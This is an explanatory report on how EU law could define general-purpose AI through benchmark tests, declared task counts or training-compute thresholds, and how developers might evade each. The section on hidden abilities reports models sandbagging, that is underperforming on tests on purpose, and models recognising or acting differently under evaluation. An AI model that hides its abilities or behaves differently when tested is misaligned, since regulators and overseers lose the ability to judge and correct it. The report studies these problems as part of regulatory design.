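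Singh and colleagues' proposals for leaderboards would help here too. They want organisers to publish every result, with no right to withdraw one, and to limit how many versions a company can test privately at the same time, for example to three. In the DeepSeek example, the lowest of three versions would score about 4.05 on average, which is still a pass. But a regulator would also have to cover testing inside the company, and it has no easy way to know how many versions a developer tried there.

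Car regulators have faced this problem before. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software switched the full emissions controls on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators had missed this for years because the official tests took place in a laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

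Volkswagen wanted its cars to do well in the test, whereas a developer avoiding the GPAI label wants its model to do badly, but in both cases the product behaves differently under test than in use. The EU's remedy for cars, since 2017, has been to require road tests for new types in addition to laboratory tests. The equivalent for AI is to test the version on sale through an ordinary customer account, without warning the developer. This is easier than testing a car on the road with portable equipment, because most developers sell access to anyone with a credit card.

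Independent testers could do this work, and some already have much of the expertise. AISI studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems in about two years. But a European tester applying a GPAI definition would have far more models to examine, because it would also have to classify small and obscure ones. It would also compete with AI companies for specialists. The tester could not buy access to a model before its release, or to one supplied only to a few business customers under contract. A developer might also recognise the tester's account from the questions it sends.

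If the developer does hand over a version for testing, the tester can check whether it matches the one on sale. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to measure how far a modified model has moved from the original, in order to decide when it counts as a new model. The direct way compares the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, which would also expose a switched version. The indirect way measures the computation and data used to make the change. When comparing versions, the regulator would need to allow for innocent differences, since even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently each time. It would also have to repeat the comparison after updates, because a developer could improve the model the day after it fails the test.

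### Missing tools and weak domains

A developer could instead submit the real model but argue for testing it without the tools or instructions that users will have. Burden and colleagues note that prompts can guide a model's reasoning and that "scaffolding", extra software around the model, can make it generate and evaluate several candidate answers. A test that leaves these out understates the capabilities of the product customers use.

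Their rule that every model must have the same tools, fixed in advance, stops developers from choosing the tools, but the regulator still has to choose them. Testing without tools would understate what most models that people now use as agents can do. A generous set of tools might let a weak model pass because of what the tools can do, and no common set will match every product. Fixing the instructions raises the same problem, because wording that suits one model may not suit another.

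A developer could also escape the definition by making its model fail a single domain, if the averaging rule penalizes one weak score, as the harmonic mean does. With a pass mark of 4.0, a model that scores 4.4 in all four of Burden and colleagues' domains would have to drop below 2.8 in one domain to fail under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, a score just below 3.0 would be enough, and under the harmonic mean, one just above 3.1. If the law required a pass in every domain, the score would only have to fall below 4.0. A rule that required three passes out of four would be harder to escape, because the developer would have to weaken the model in two domains.

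Selling a model with such a gap is not necessarily cheating, because the product does lack the ability. But customers may be able to fill the gap themselves. For example, if a developer leaves a model poor at arithmetic, customers can build it into a product that gives it a calculator. The developer then avoids the law, and the customers lose little. The choice between averaging rules therefore also affects how easily a developer can avoid the law.

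### Hidden abilities

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by choice of either the developer or the model. A developer can make a model underperform selectively. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence at that point that they do so spontaneously. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

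A model can notice that it is being tested without behaving differently, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) provides some tentative evidence of different behaviour, finding that a related model cheated less often when told that its task belonged to a benchmark. These results do not show that a model would hide its abilities to avoid a legal label. The more immediate concern is that a developer would train its model to hide them.

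One way to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is to fine-tune the model before testing it. If a little training on correct answers makes the score jump, the model may have had the ability all along. AISI compared ten detection methods in an "auditing game" published in December 2025. One team prepared a group of models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging.

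When a score rises after fine-tuning, an evaluator can't be sure whether the training recovered an ability or taught a new one. This matters less if the law counts what a model can do after some adaptation, as Gutierrez and colleagues proposed, because a newly learned ability may also count. But if the law counts only what the model can do as sold, testing after fine-tuning could wrongly classify some models as general-purpose.

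The regulator would also have to limit how much fine-tuning the evaluator does, since enough of it would in effect produce a different model. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters or to a service that adjusts them, which a developer may be reluctant to give. It also raises computing costs, so a regulator would probably reserve it for models that score suspiciously low for their size or price.

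### Pass marks that go out of date

A fixed pass mark could classify models badly even if every developer were honest, because scores can rise quickly. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, in a paper of the same name and reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2. That rise took less than two years, though some of it may be due to the tools.

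If a legislature had set the pass mark at 50 per cent in early 2025, its law would have covered no models, although several on sale could already write, translate, program and summarise. By late 2026 the same law would have covered the leading models. The exam was too hard to separate general-purpose AI from fixed-purpose AI, and a pass mark on it would instead have measured how close a model was to expert level.

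By contrast, an easier benchmark cannot distinguish between most models once they score near the maximum. This matters mainly if the legislature wants to cover only the stronger models. Burden and colleagues note that scores may level off below 100 per cent because some questions have wrong official answers.

Legislation is slow compared with these changes. Burden and colleagues designed their approach to remain relevant for about two years, while the AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. The Act's text would therefore be a poor place for the threshold. A regulator could set it in secondary rules and revise it, but companies would then be less certain of their status and could lobby for a higher threshold at each revision.

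Another reply is to set the pass mark relative to current models. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe a way to do this for the Act's upper tier. They apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions on which models' scores differ most, to a diverse set of existing benchmarks. This condenses many results into a simple measure of capability, which a regulator can use to identify the models that match the most advanced ones. New benchmarks can replace old ones once models score near the maximum on them.

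A pass mark set relative to the best model suits the upper tier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It suits the basic GPAI definition less well. Suppose the pass mark were three-quarters of the best ADeLe score. If GPT-4o led with 3.90, the mark would be 2.93. Once OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33, the mark would rise to 4.00, and GPT-4o would stop being general-purpose although nothing about it had changed. The mark would no longer measure whether a model can do a wide range of tasks.

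### What the suite cannot test

A test suite can only detect the kinds of generality its items cover. Prandi and colleagues list 23 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google commonly use, and nearly all consist of written questions or programming problems, mostly in English. They also criticise benchmarks for being culturally narrow and for using exam-style formats that are poorly suited to changing situations. A model built for Finnish or Greek could fail such tests even if it is general-purpose for its users. A model that mainly carries out long tasks on a computer might also be better at its work than its exam scores suggest.

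Translating the items would help with language, but a translation can make a question easier or harder, so someone would have to recheck the ratings in each language. The regulator would probably have to fund the missing items for speech, images and robotics, since developers that benefit from the gap have no reason to.

Even a very large benchmark suite can leave whole areas untested. Prandi and colleagues sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for GPAI models lists as relevant to systemic risk. On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, although these abilities matter more for the upper tier than for the basic definition.

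Finally, a developer cannot run the benchmark on a model until it has been trained, so the developer would learn the model's legal status only after paying for the training. This makes it hard to plan for duties such as documenting the training data. The regulator could not use the test to supervise the training either.

Evaluators could test unfinished versions during training, or extrapolate from smaller models in the same family. Both methods would give an early warning but require extra testing. Neither would be conclusive, because Burden and colleagues found that some abilities appear with less computation than others, and later fine-tuning can change the scores.

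### Penalties for misleading the regulator

Since no technical check catches every false result, the law would also have to punish companies that submit one. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States over its cheating on emissions tests and to pay 4.3 billion dollars in criminal and civil penalties. Article 101 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to fine the provider of a GPAI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as supplying misleading information in response to a request.

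Fines deter cheating only if the regulator has a reasonable chance of detecting it. Suppose GPAI status would cost a company €200,000 and the fine for cheating would be €15 million. In purely financial terms, cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below about 1.3 per cent. If the fine were €1 million, which is more plausible for a small firm, cheating would pay at any chance below 20 per cent. Penalties therefore cannot replace independent testing, and they add to the need for it.

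A benchmark-based definition would also leave a gap in Article 101, which applies to providers of GPAI models. A company whose model had failed the test would not formally be one. To close the gap, the legislature would have to extend the duty of honesty to anyone who submits a model for testing or claims that their model falls below the threshold. The regulator would still have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which is straightforward if it finds software that detects the test, but much harder if the company submitted an early version on time and then, like most developers, kept improving it.

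## How would counting declared tasks work, and what could a developer leave out?

Counting tasks would save a regulator most of the cost of testing. Uuk and colleagues reprint a fallback definition from Nicolas Moës, who labelled it "OK/temporary" and preferred his benchmark test. The fallback definition covers systems that, without substantial modification, "can be reasonably foreseen to carry out a broad range of tasks" from an official EU list. Moës suggested ten tasks as a possible minimum.

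His wording doesn't specify who would foresee the tasks. The cheapest arrangement is to ask the provider to tick the tasks its system can do on an official list, with ten ticks making the system general-purpose. A small company could fill in the form in a day and pay nothing for computing time. It could also predict its legal status before training a model, since it already knows what it plans to sell. The form would also work for images, speech and robots, for which ADeLe has no test items.

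### Choosing the list

The EU has no official list of tasks, and the Commission later decided against writing one for the final Act. Uuk and colleagues suggest that European standardisation bodies could produce a list, and they describe several existing ones. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, has about 19,500 statements of what people do in particular jobs. It also groups work into about 300 broader activities, such as analysing data and coaching. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including finding the legal moves in a chess position and working out whether a logical expression is true.

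| List | Entries | Ten entries as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET task statements | about 19,500 | 0.05% |
| O*NET work activities | about 300 | 3.3% |
| BIG-bench tasks | 213 | 4.7% |

The choice of list therefore matters as much as the threshold. O*NET averages 65 task statements per work activity, so a rule requiring ten activities would correspond to roughly 650 statements. Uuk and colleagues also mention the categories in the *AI Index*, an annual report from Stanford University. They name seven broad categories, including language, speech and computer vision, so no system could reach ten unless the subcategories counted too.

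Long task lists contain near-duplicates. Uuk and colleagues note that O*NET has separate statements for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. The same skill can also appear many times, because the statements belong to particular occupations. Editors, secretaries and legal assistants all proofread documents, so the maker of a spelling checker might have to tick an entry for each and could declare more than ten tasks even though the product is not general-purpose.

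The lists also have gaps. BIG-bench tests only language models, so even a versatile image generator would score zero on it. O*NET is much broader, but it describes paid work, and a model may have abilities that no occupation needs.

### One task or twenty

A program that translates among five languages does one task if the list has a single entry for translation, ten if each pair of languages counts, and 20 if each direction counts, with Finnish to Greek and Greek to Finnish as separate tasks. For n languages there are n × (n − 1) directions. Four languages give 12, which exceeds Moës's ten. A program that only translates among the 24 official EU languages would score 552.

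A provider that wrote its own task descriptions could make the same argument in reverse and declare only one task, continuing a text, since everything a language model does is in some sense that task. An official list prevents this only if its entries are specific.

Definitions of a task do not remove the difficulty. According to *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a task describes a distinct type of problem, the way someone defines a goal, or the actions a system must carry out. The translation program solves one type of problem but has 20 goals. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a brief from the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, gives the example of a system that recognises both skin cancer and potholes, and counts these as two quite different purposes. Under Engler and Renda's rule, which separates tasks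 by the form of the response, the system does one task, recognising things in pictures.

A task count can also differ greatly from an expert's view of how general a system is. The brief includes AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, among its examples of influential general-purpose systems. Most lists would count that as one task, unless they had separate entries for scouting, building and fighting.

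Uuk and colleagues want the list's entries to be abstract enough to be meaningful but still easy to apply. They also suggest replacing the list with a general rule for telling tasks apart, which would help with tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Engler and Renda's rule is the best candidate so far, but people would apply it differently. For example, a summary and a list of key points might count as one form of response or two. A provider that wanted to stay under ten would choose the reading that gave the lower number, and could do so without lying.

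### Tasks done badly

Moës's definition depends on whether a system can "carry out" a task and does not specify how well. Read literally, it classifies even Uuk and colleagues' crude autocomplete program as general-purpose.

If the law counted only tasks that a system does competently, someone would have to judge competence. A provider whose system does ten tasks could leave translation undeclared by saying that the translations are clumsy, even if customers used them every day. A regulator could set a pass mark for each task, but it would then need a benchmark for every task. A single score might not be enough either. Uuk and colleagues cite HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models on several measures at once, because a system that benefits society has to do more than give accurate answers.

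A law might use a task's popularity, instead of the system's quality, to decide whether the task counts. Few people keep using an assistant for a task it does badly, so a task could count once a certain number of customers used the system for it. But this evidence would appear only after release, and the provider would hold it.

### What the provider intends and what the system can do

Suppose a company builds a large language model and sells it only as a cooking assistant. The company intends a couple of tasks, such as suggesting recipes and adjusting quantities. It can foresee several others, such as writing shopping lists, translating recipes and planning meals for someone with diabetes. The model can also draft a contract or correct a computer program, although few cooks would ask it to. The assistant stays well below a threshold of ten tasks if only intended tasks count, could fall on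 either side if foreseeable tasks count, and easily exceeds it if everything the model can do counts.

Each standard needs different evidence. Instructions and advertisements show what a provider intends, and tests show what a system can do. Foreseeability means judging what a sensible provider would have expected. EU product safety law already requires manufacturers to make this judgement. A chair maker, for example, has to expect that people will stand on its chairs.

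EU drafts differed on whether to define general-purpose AI by a system's abilities or its provider's intentions. The early wording, "able to perform generally applicable functions", referred to ability. The Future of Life Institute kept this reference in its own proposal and added that a general-purpose system can have both intended and unintended purposes. The Council's December 2022 text instead covered any system that "is intended by the provider to perform" such functions and set no minimum number of them.

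In *General Purpose AI*, a brief for the Dutch organisation ALLAI, Muller (2023) pointed out that nearly every current AI system recognises patterns and that the Council's list of functions ended with "and others". She thought the wording would create legal uncertainty and loopholes. It was too broad because it covered simple pattern detectors, but also too narrow because the cooking assistant's provider could avoid it by saying that it intended only cooking advice.

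The Council used the provider's intentions to decide whether a system counted as general-purpose, but not to decide its duties. A general-purpose system had to meet requirements for high-risk AI if it *might* be used in a high-risk way, whatever its provider intended. The Commission was to adapt those requirements to GPAI within 18 months of the law's entry into force.

### The exemption for excluded uses

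The December text kept the French presidency's exemption from these duties for providers whose instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. Such a system would still have been classed as general-purpose, but its provider would have had almost no extra duties.

When excluding the uses, the provider had to act in good faith and have no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it detected or heard about misuse, it had to take necessary and proportionate steps to prevent more.

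Who could use this exemption depended on the meaning of "sufficient reason". A company that sells a language model to the general public can guess that some customer will use it to sort job applications. Under a strict reading, such a company could never have used the exemption, while a lenient reading would have let it rely on its terms of use until someone proved that a particular customer was breaking them. The text did not specify how much evidence was enough or state outright that a provider would lose the exemption after misuse came to light.

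Myers West and colleagues supported the Council's definition and shared Gahntz and Pershan's objection to such exemptions. In its summary of their brief, the AI Now Institute warns that a standard legal disclaimer would leave responsibility with customers who cannot manage all the risks.

### Ways to stay under ten

A provider can stay under a threshold of ten declared tasks by declaring nine. It only has to change a form, whereas a developer that wants to fail a benchmark has to submit a weaker model or hide some abilities. The drafts of the AI Act limited this a little by treating sales material as part of the evidence for a system's purpose, so a company could not safely advertise 15 tasks and declare nine. But it could advertise "an assistant for your working day", which names no task, and let reviewers and users tell others about the undeclared tasks.

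A provider could also forbid all other tasks in its terms of use. If it never enforces the ban, it gives up nothing and its customers keep the full model. A regulator can check whether the provider enforces the ban, for example with filters that block forbidden requests. Filters do narrow the product, though users sometimes find ways around them. A task count that ignored unenforced bans would close most of this loophole.

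Splitting the product is harder to deal with. Suppose a company sells one model as a writing tool with five tasks, a programming tool with four and a study aid with six. The model does 15 tasks, but each product has fewer than ten. If the law counts tasks per system, none of the three qualifies as general-purpose.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, faces a similar problem because it also relies partly on user thresholds. Its Article 13 forbids companies to split up a service to stay below them, but someone still has to decide what counts as one service. Bellissens (2026) describes a dispute about this in *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*. The Commission had designated Facebook, Messenger and Marketplace, and Meta argued that Messenger and Marketplace were not gateways in their own right. In June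 2026 the General Court, the EU court that hears such challenges first, annulled the designation for Marketplace only.

A law on AI could avoid much of this argument by counting tasks per model. The company with three products would have to add up the tasks of all its products that run on the same model. The regulator could require providers to state which model each product uses, and it would be easier to show that such a statement was false than that a provider had misjudged a model's abilities.

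Moës's phrase "without substantial modification" could also allow a developer to leave out tasks. Tasks that need only a prompt would count, because a prompt doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning is less clear, and Engler and Renda thought that a buyer's fine-tuning probably was a substantial modification under the 2021 draft. A developer could therefore sell a model that does little until the customer trains it further, and truthfully declare only a few tasks. Gutierrez and colleagues' definition avoids this because it includes tasks that a system can do after adaptation.

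### The case of AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, the role-playing game that Uuk and colleagues cite, shows how much intended, foreseeable and possible tasks can differ. Its players could use GPT-3's other abilities without leaving the story. For instance, a player could have a character ask a wizard to explain a point of history, and GPT-3 would give the explanation as the wizard's reply.

If the law had counted the tasks that Latitude, the studio behind the game, intended, the game would have scored one, for interactive storytelling. If it had counted the tasks the game could perform, the score would have been close to GPT-3's. Which tasks were foreseeable is debatable, but Latitude would have had difficulty denying that it expected some beyond storytelling, because it let players enter any text into a model with well-known general abilities.

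A law that regulated models would have covered GPT-3 whatever Latitude declared for AI Dungeon, because OpenAI openly sold the model for many uses and would have had to tick far more than ten boxes. The loophole is more serious when one company trains the model and sells it only as a game. The regulator then has only that company's declaration, and nobody else advertises what the model can do.

The interface affects whether a product with a narrow label can be used for other tasks. If the cooking assistant had buttons for "suggest a recipe" and "halve the quantities" and no text box, users could not ask it for a contract. The law could reasonably require a provider that wants to count only a few tasks to show that its product restricts users in this way.

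### What developers do not know

Even an honest declaration can be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute notes that GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to process natural language, unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. Uuk and colleagues explain that some abilities become apparent only when someone gives a model a particular kind of input, so its makers and users may not know everything it can do. A declared list therefore gives only a minimum number of tasks.

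This gap matters more for products close to the threshold. A company might declare eight tasks in good faith and learn a year later that its customers have found three more. The gap matters less for the best-known models, because the maker of a modern chatbot can easily name ten tasks, and an undiscovered eleventh would not change the result.

The law would have to decide what happens when a customer discovers a task that the provider didn't declare. If the duties began at once, a customer's online post could make a provider subject to them with no time to prepare. If the original declaration stood, providers would have good reason not to look for further abilities. A workable rule might require providers to update their declarations within a few months of learning about a new task, and to keep a record of what customers report.

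### Bundles of narrow tools

Counting tasks per system can also classify too many products as general-purpose. Moës's definition would cover an office package of ten tools, each trained for its own job, such as translation or spam filtering. Gutierrez and colleagues would not count such a bundle as general-purpose. Excluding the bundle makes sense because a regulator can look up each tool's purpose and apply the ordinary rules to it.

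Counting per model solves both this problem and the splitting problem, because it adds up the tasks of all products that share a model and separates the tasks of different models that share a product. Counting is still awkward when an assistant passes each request to one of several specialised models, each of which does only a few tasks. But something has to read the request and choose where to send it, and if that is a language model that can understand any request, it may itself be general-purpose.

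### Would foreseeability, audits and fines help?

The obvious way to close the loopholes is to stop relying on the provider's intentions. Muller proposed that a general-purpose system should count as high-risk whenever a high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable. She accepted that nobody can foresee everything, but argued that it was fair to ask providers with such wide influence to think ahead. Moës's definition applies the same idea to the number of tasks. A provider that declared nine tasks would lose its case if a sensible company in its position would have expected a tenth.

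This standard handles unenforced bans well, because a provider can foresee that people will ignore them. Providers also can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't look for an ability, at least when similar models are known to have it. Its weakness is that companies and regulators can disagree about what was foreseeable, and only a court can settle the disagreement. Muller conceded that her version could make GPAI systems always subject to the high-risk requirements, even in harmless settings, in which case foreseeability would no longer distinguish one general-purpose system from another.

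Audits could complement declarations, since an auditor can disprove a declaration of nine tasks by finding one more. Suppose the official list has 300 entries and a provider declares nine, but its model can do 30. An auditor who tried 30 of the other 291 entries at random would find at least one undeclared task about nine times in ten. If the model could do only ten tasks, the same audit would find the undeclared one about one time in ten. Audits would therefore usually catch providers that hide many tasks, but would miss many of those that hide only a few.

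An auditor who tries out tasks is testing what the system can do, so a declared count with audits becomes a capability test preceded by a form. The form still saves money, because the regulator can accept declarations of ten or more tasks without checking and concentrate on companies that declare fewer. But the audit needs a standard for success on each task, and it has the same problems as benchmark tests, including the possibility that a model performs worse while being tested.

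Fines would deter a provider only if the regulator could show that the provider knew, or should have known, about the missing task. An internal email or a sales presentation would prove that the provider knew. Without such evidence, the provider can say it never tested for that ability, which will sometimes be true. A foreseeability standard also helps here, because the regulator has to show only what a competent provider would have found out.

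### Self-reported numbers under the Digital Services Act

The EU already relies partly on self-reported figures for another threshold. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each service publishes its own number every six months, and the Commission then decides which services to designate as very large. Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the Commission may use the published figure, figures that it or a national regulator has requested, or any other available information. A company therefore cannot avoid designation just by publishing a low number.

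The German fashion retailer Zalando tested this arrangement in court. Its site had more than 83 million monthly users and sold both Zalando's own stock and goods from other sellers. Only the sales by other sellers made it a platform under the DSA. Zalando used the value of those sales to estimate that about 30 million users were relevant, which would have kept it below the threshold. The General Court ruled against the company in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen them.

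A similar rule would greatly improve a task count. The law could presume that every task a model can do is open to its users unless the provider shows that it is not. The maker of a text adventure with an open text box could not show this, just as Zalando could not separate its visitors. The maker of a face-recognition system could, because its product does nothing without a picture of a face. Providers, not the regulator, would then bear the consequences of not knowing what their models can do.

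The presumption would also cover some systems by mistake. The General Court accepted this kind of error for the DSA. According to Garot, it reasoned that an overestimate does little harm when all that matters legally is whether a number exceeds a threshold, while an underestimate would defeat the law's purpose. This reasoning is less convincing for AI. A service with close to 45 million users has lawyers and data analysts, but a company with a ten-task model may have only a few employees and no easy way to prove what its model cannot do.

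Amazon also contested its designation. According to Pingen (2025), in *GC*, Amazon itself reported more than 45 million users, and it challenged the rules instead of the count. The General Court dismissed its case in November 2025. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the court found the costs to Amazon's business justified and did not think other ways of choosing platforms were necessarily more proportionate. Both Amazon and Zalando have appealed. The judgment gives some support to a legislature that picks a clear number for AI, though it concerned the risks of very large marketplaces and not the number of things a product can do.

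The Commission ended the adult site Stripchat's designation in May 2025, but Stripchat kept trying to have the original 2023 decision annulled. It argued that new user figures showed it should never have been in the top category (Brandstätter, 2025). The General Court allowed the case to continue although the designation had ended (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026), and upheld the Commission's decision on 14 October 2026 (Baldari, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*, 2026). An AI company that had dropped below a task threshold might likewise spend years disputing a designation it no longer had.

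The first judgments in these cases came more than two years after the Commission designated Zalando and Amazon in April 2023. The companies could not put off their duties until then. Amazon won a temporary suspension of its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned it. A rule that duties apply during a legal challenge would matter even more for AI than for platforms, because a model may be obsolete within a year.

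The DSA provides less evidence about fines, which can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. By February 2026, according to Peers, the Commission had issued only one final decision finding a breach, fining X €120 million over its blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. None of the breaches concerned user numbers, so nobody yet knows whether the threat of a fine makes companies count honestly.

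Outsiders could check a declared task count more easily than a user count under the DSA. Anyone with an account can ask a model to do a tenth task, whereas outsiders cannot see a platform's visitor records and have to estimate traffic. But counting tasks would produce many more disputes about what to count and how, because a task, unlike a user, is not a natural unit. Even the meaning of "active" user was disputed. Zalando complained that each platform could use its own method, so that some would overestimate and others underestimate. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reports that the company still considered the method unclear after the judgment.

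The DSA also shows how poorly a general-purpose product fits a list of functions. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission classed it as a very large online search engine, although people also use ChatGPT to write, translate and program.

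The General Court has also ruled on how the Commission must adopt a counting method. Meta and TikTok challenged the supervision fees that the Commission charges large platforms, which depend on user numbers. The court let the Commission use estimates from outside companies but annulled the fee decisions because they set out the counting method, which belonged in a delegated act, a binding rule that the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The court gave the Commission a year to adopt one and, as Garot explains, required one uniform method for the whole DSA. The Commission has appealed.

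If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a regulator would have to set out what counts as a task in a binding list, rather than through informal guidance or case-by-case decisions. It would also have to amend the list through a formal procedure each time a new kind of task appeared.

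## What does a training-compute threshold measure, and why do regulators use one?

A compute threshold measures training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model, so it needs no list of tasks. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in several US laws.

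A training-compute threshold measures how much computation was used to train a model, not what the model can do. A regulator who uses one to define general-purpose AI therefore needs a reason to think that more computation produces a more general model.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two standard methods. One starts from the model's design:

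C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 3 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

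The formula suits "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula overestimates compute unless P counts only the parameters in use.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the training run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation. The total is 1,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 10^24 FLOP.

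Utilisation is often the least certain of the four numbers. In this example, a utilisation of 30 per cent would give an estimate of 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and 50 per cent would give 1.3 × 10^24. An error of that size matters only for models close to a threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent.

The hardware method also works for someone who knows little about a model's design. The Commission used it for an image generator whose published description listed 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, it estimated about 10^23 FLOP.

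Compute can rank models differently from size. One language model in the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so training it took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission considers it an advantage that compute combines size and data in one number, since the law then needs one threshold instead of two.

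### Why compute tracks ability

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The remaining error is called the loss. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and they call this pattern a scaling law. A simple version is:

Loss = a × C^(−b)

C is again the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 11 per cent. Because each cut takes ten times as much compute as the last, it makes sense to set thresholds in powers of ten.

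A lower loss matters to a regulator only if the model is also more capable. It usually is, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the relationship is uneven. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Scaling laws also describe past results, and the pattern may not continue.

Training compute has already become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total. Two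 models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in ability. But Bengio and colleagues also find that more computation in the initial training still makes models better, so a large difference in training compute is still evidence of a difference in ability.

All this concerns how able a model is, but a very able model can still be narrow. Loss measures how well a model predicts the kind of data its developer trained it on. If the data are broad text, such as contracts, recipes, news and computer programs, the model has to learn something about all of them to predict the next word well. If the data are chess games, more compute produces a better chess player. The Commission gives the example of a chess or video-game model trained with 10^24 FLOP, about 11 times as much as the 3-billion-parameter language model above. It concludes that the model is not general-purpose if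 it can only play games. A compute threshold for general-purpose AI therefore needs a second condition, about either the training data or what the model can produce.

The same amount of compute can mean different things even within science, and Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biology. They note that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Data quality matters much more for these tools, and there is little research on whether scaling laws apply to them.

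### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. They cite its correlation with ability and several practical advantages.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies already make this calculation for their own budgets. An early estimate lets a regulator require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. The calculation also takes little work because it needs only a few numbers from the developer's records.

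Outsiders can check the result without access to the training data or the model's design, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, suggest comparing the results of the two methods. Suppose a developer declares the 3-billion-parameter model above, which took 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The 1,000 chips in the hardware example would finish that job in about two and a half days. If the developer's bill shows 30 days, the regulator has good reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

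Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. They limit this claim to a given design and training method, since better methods can produce the same ability with less compute.

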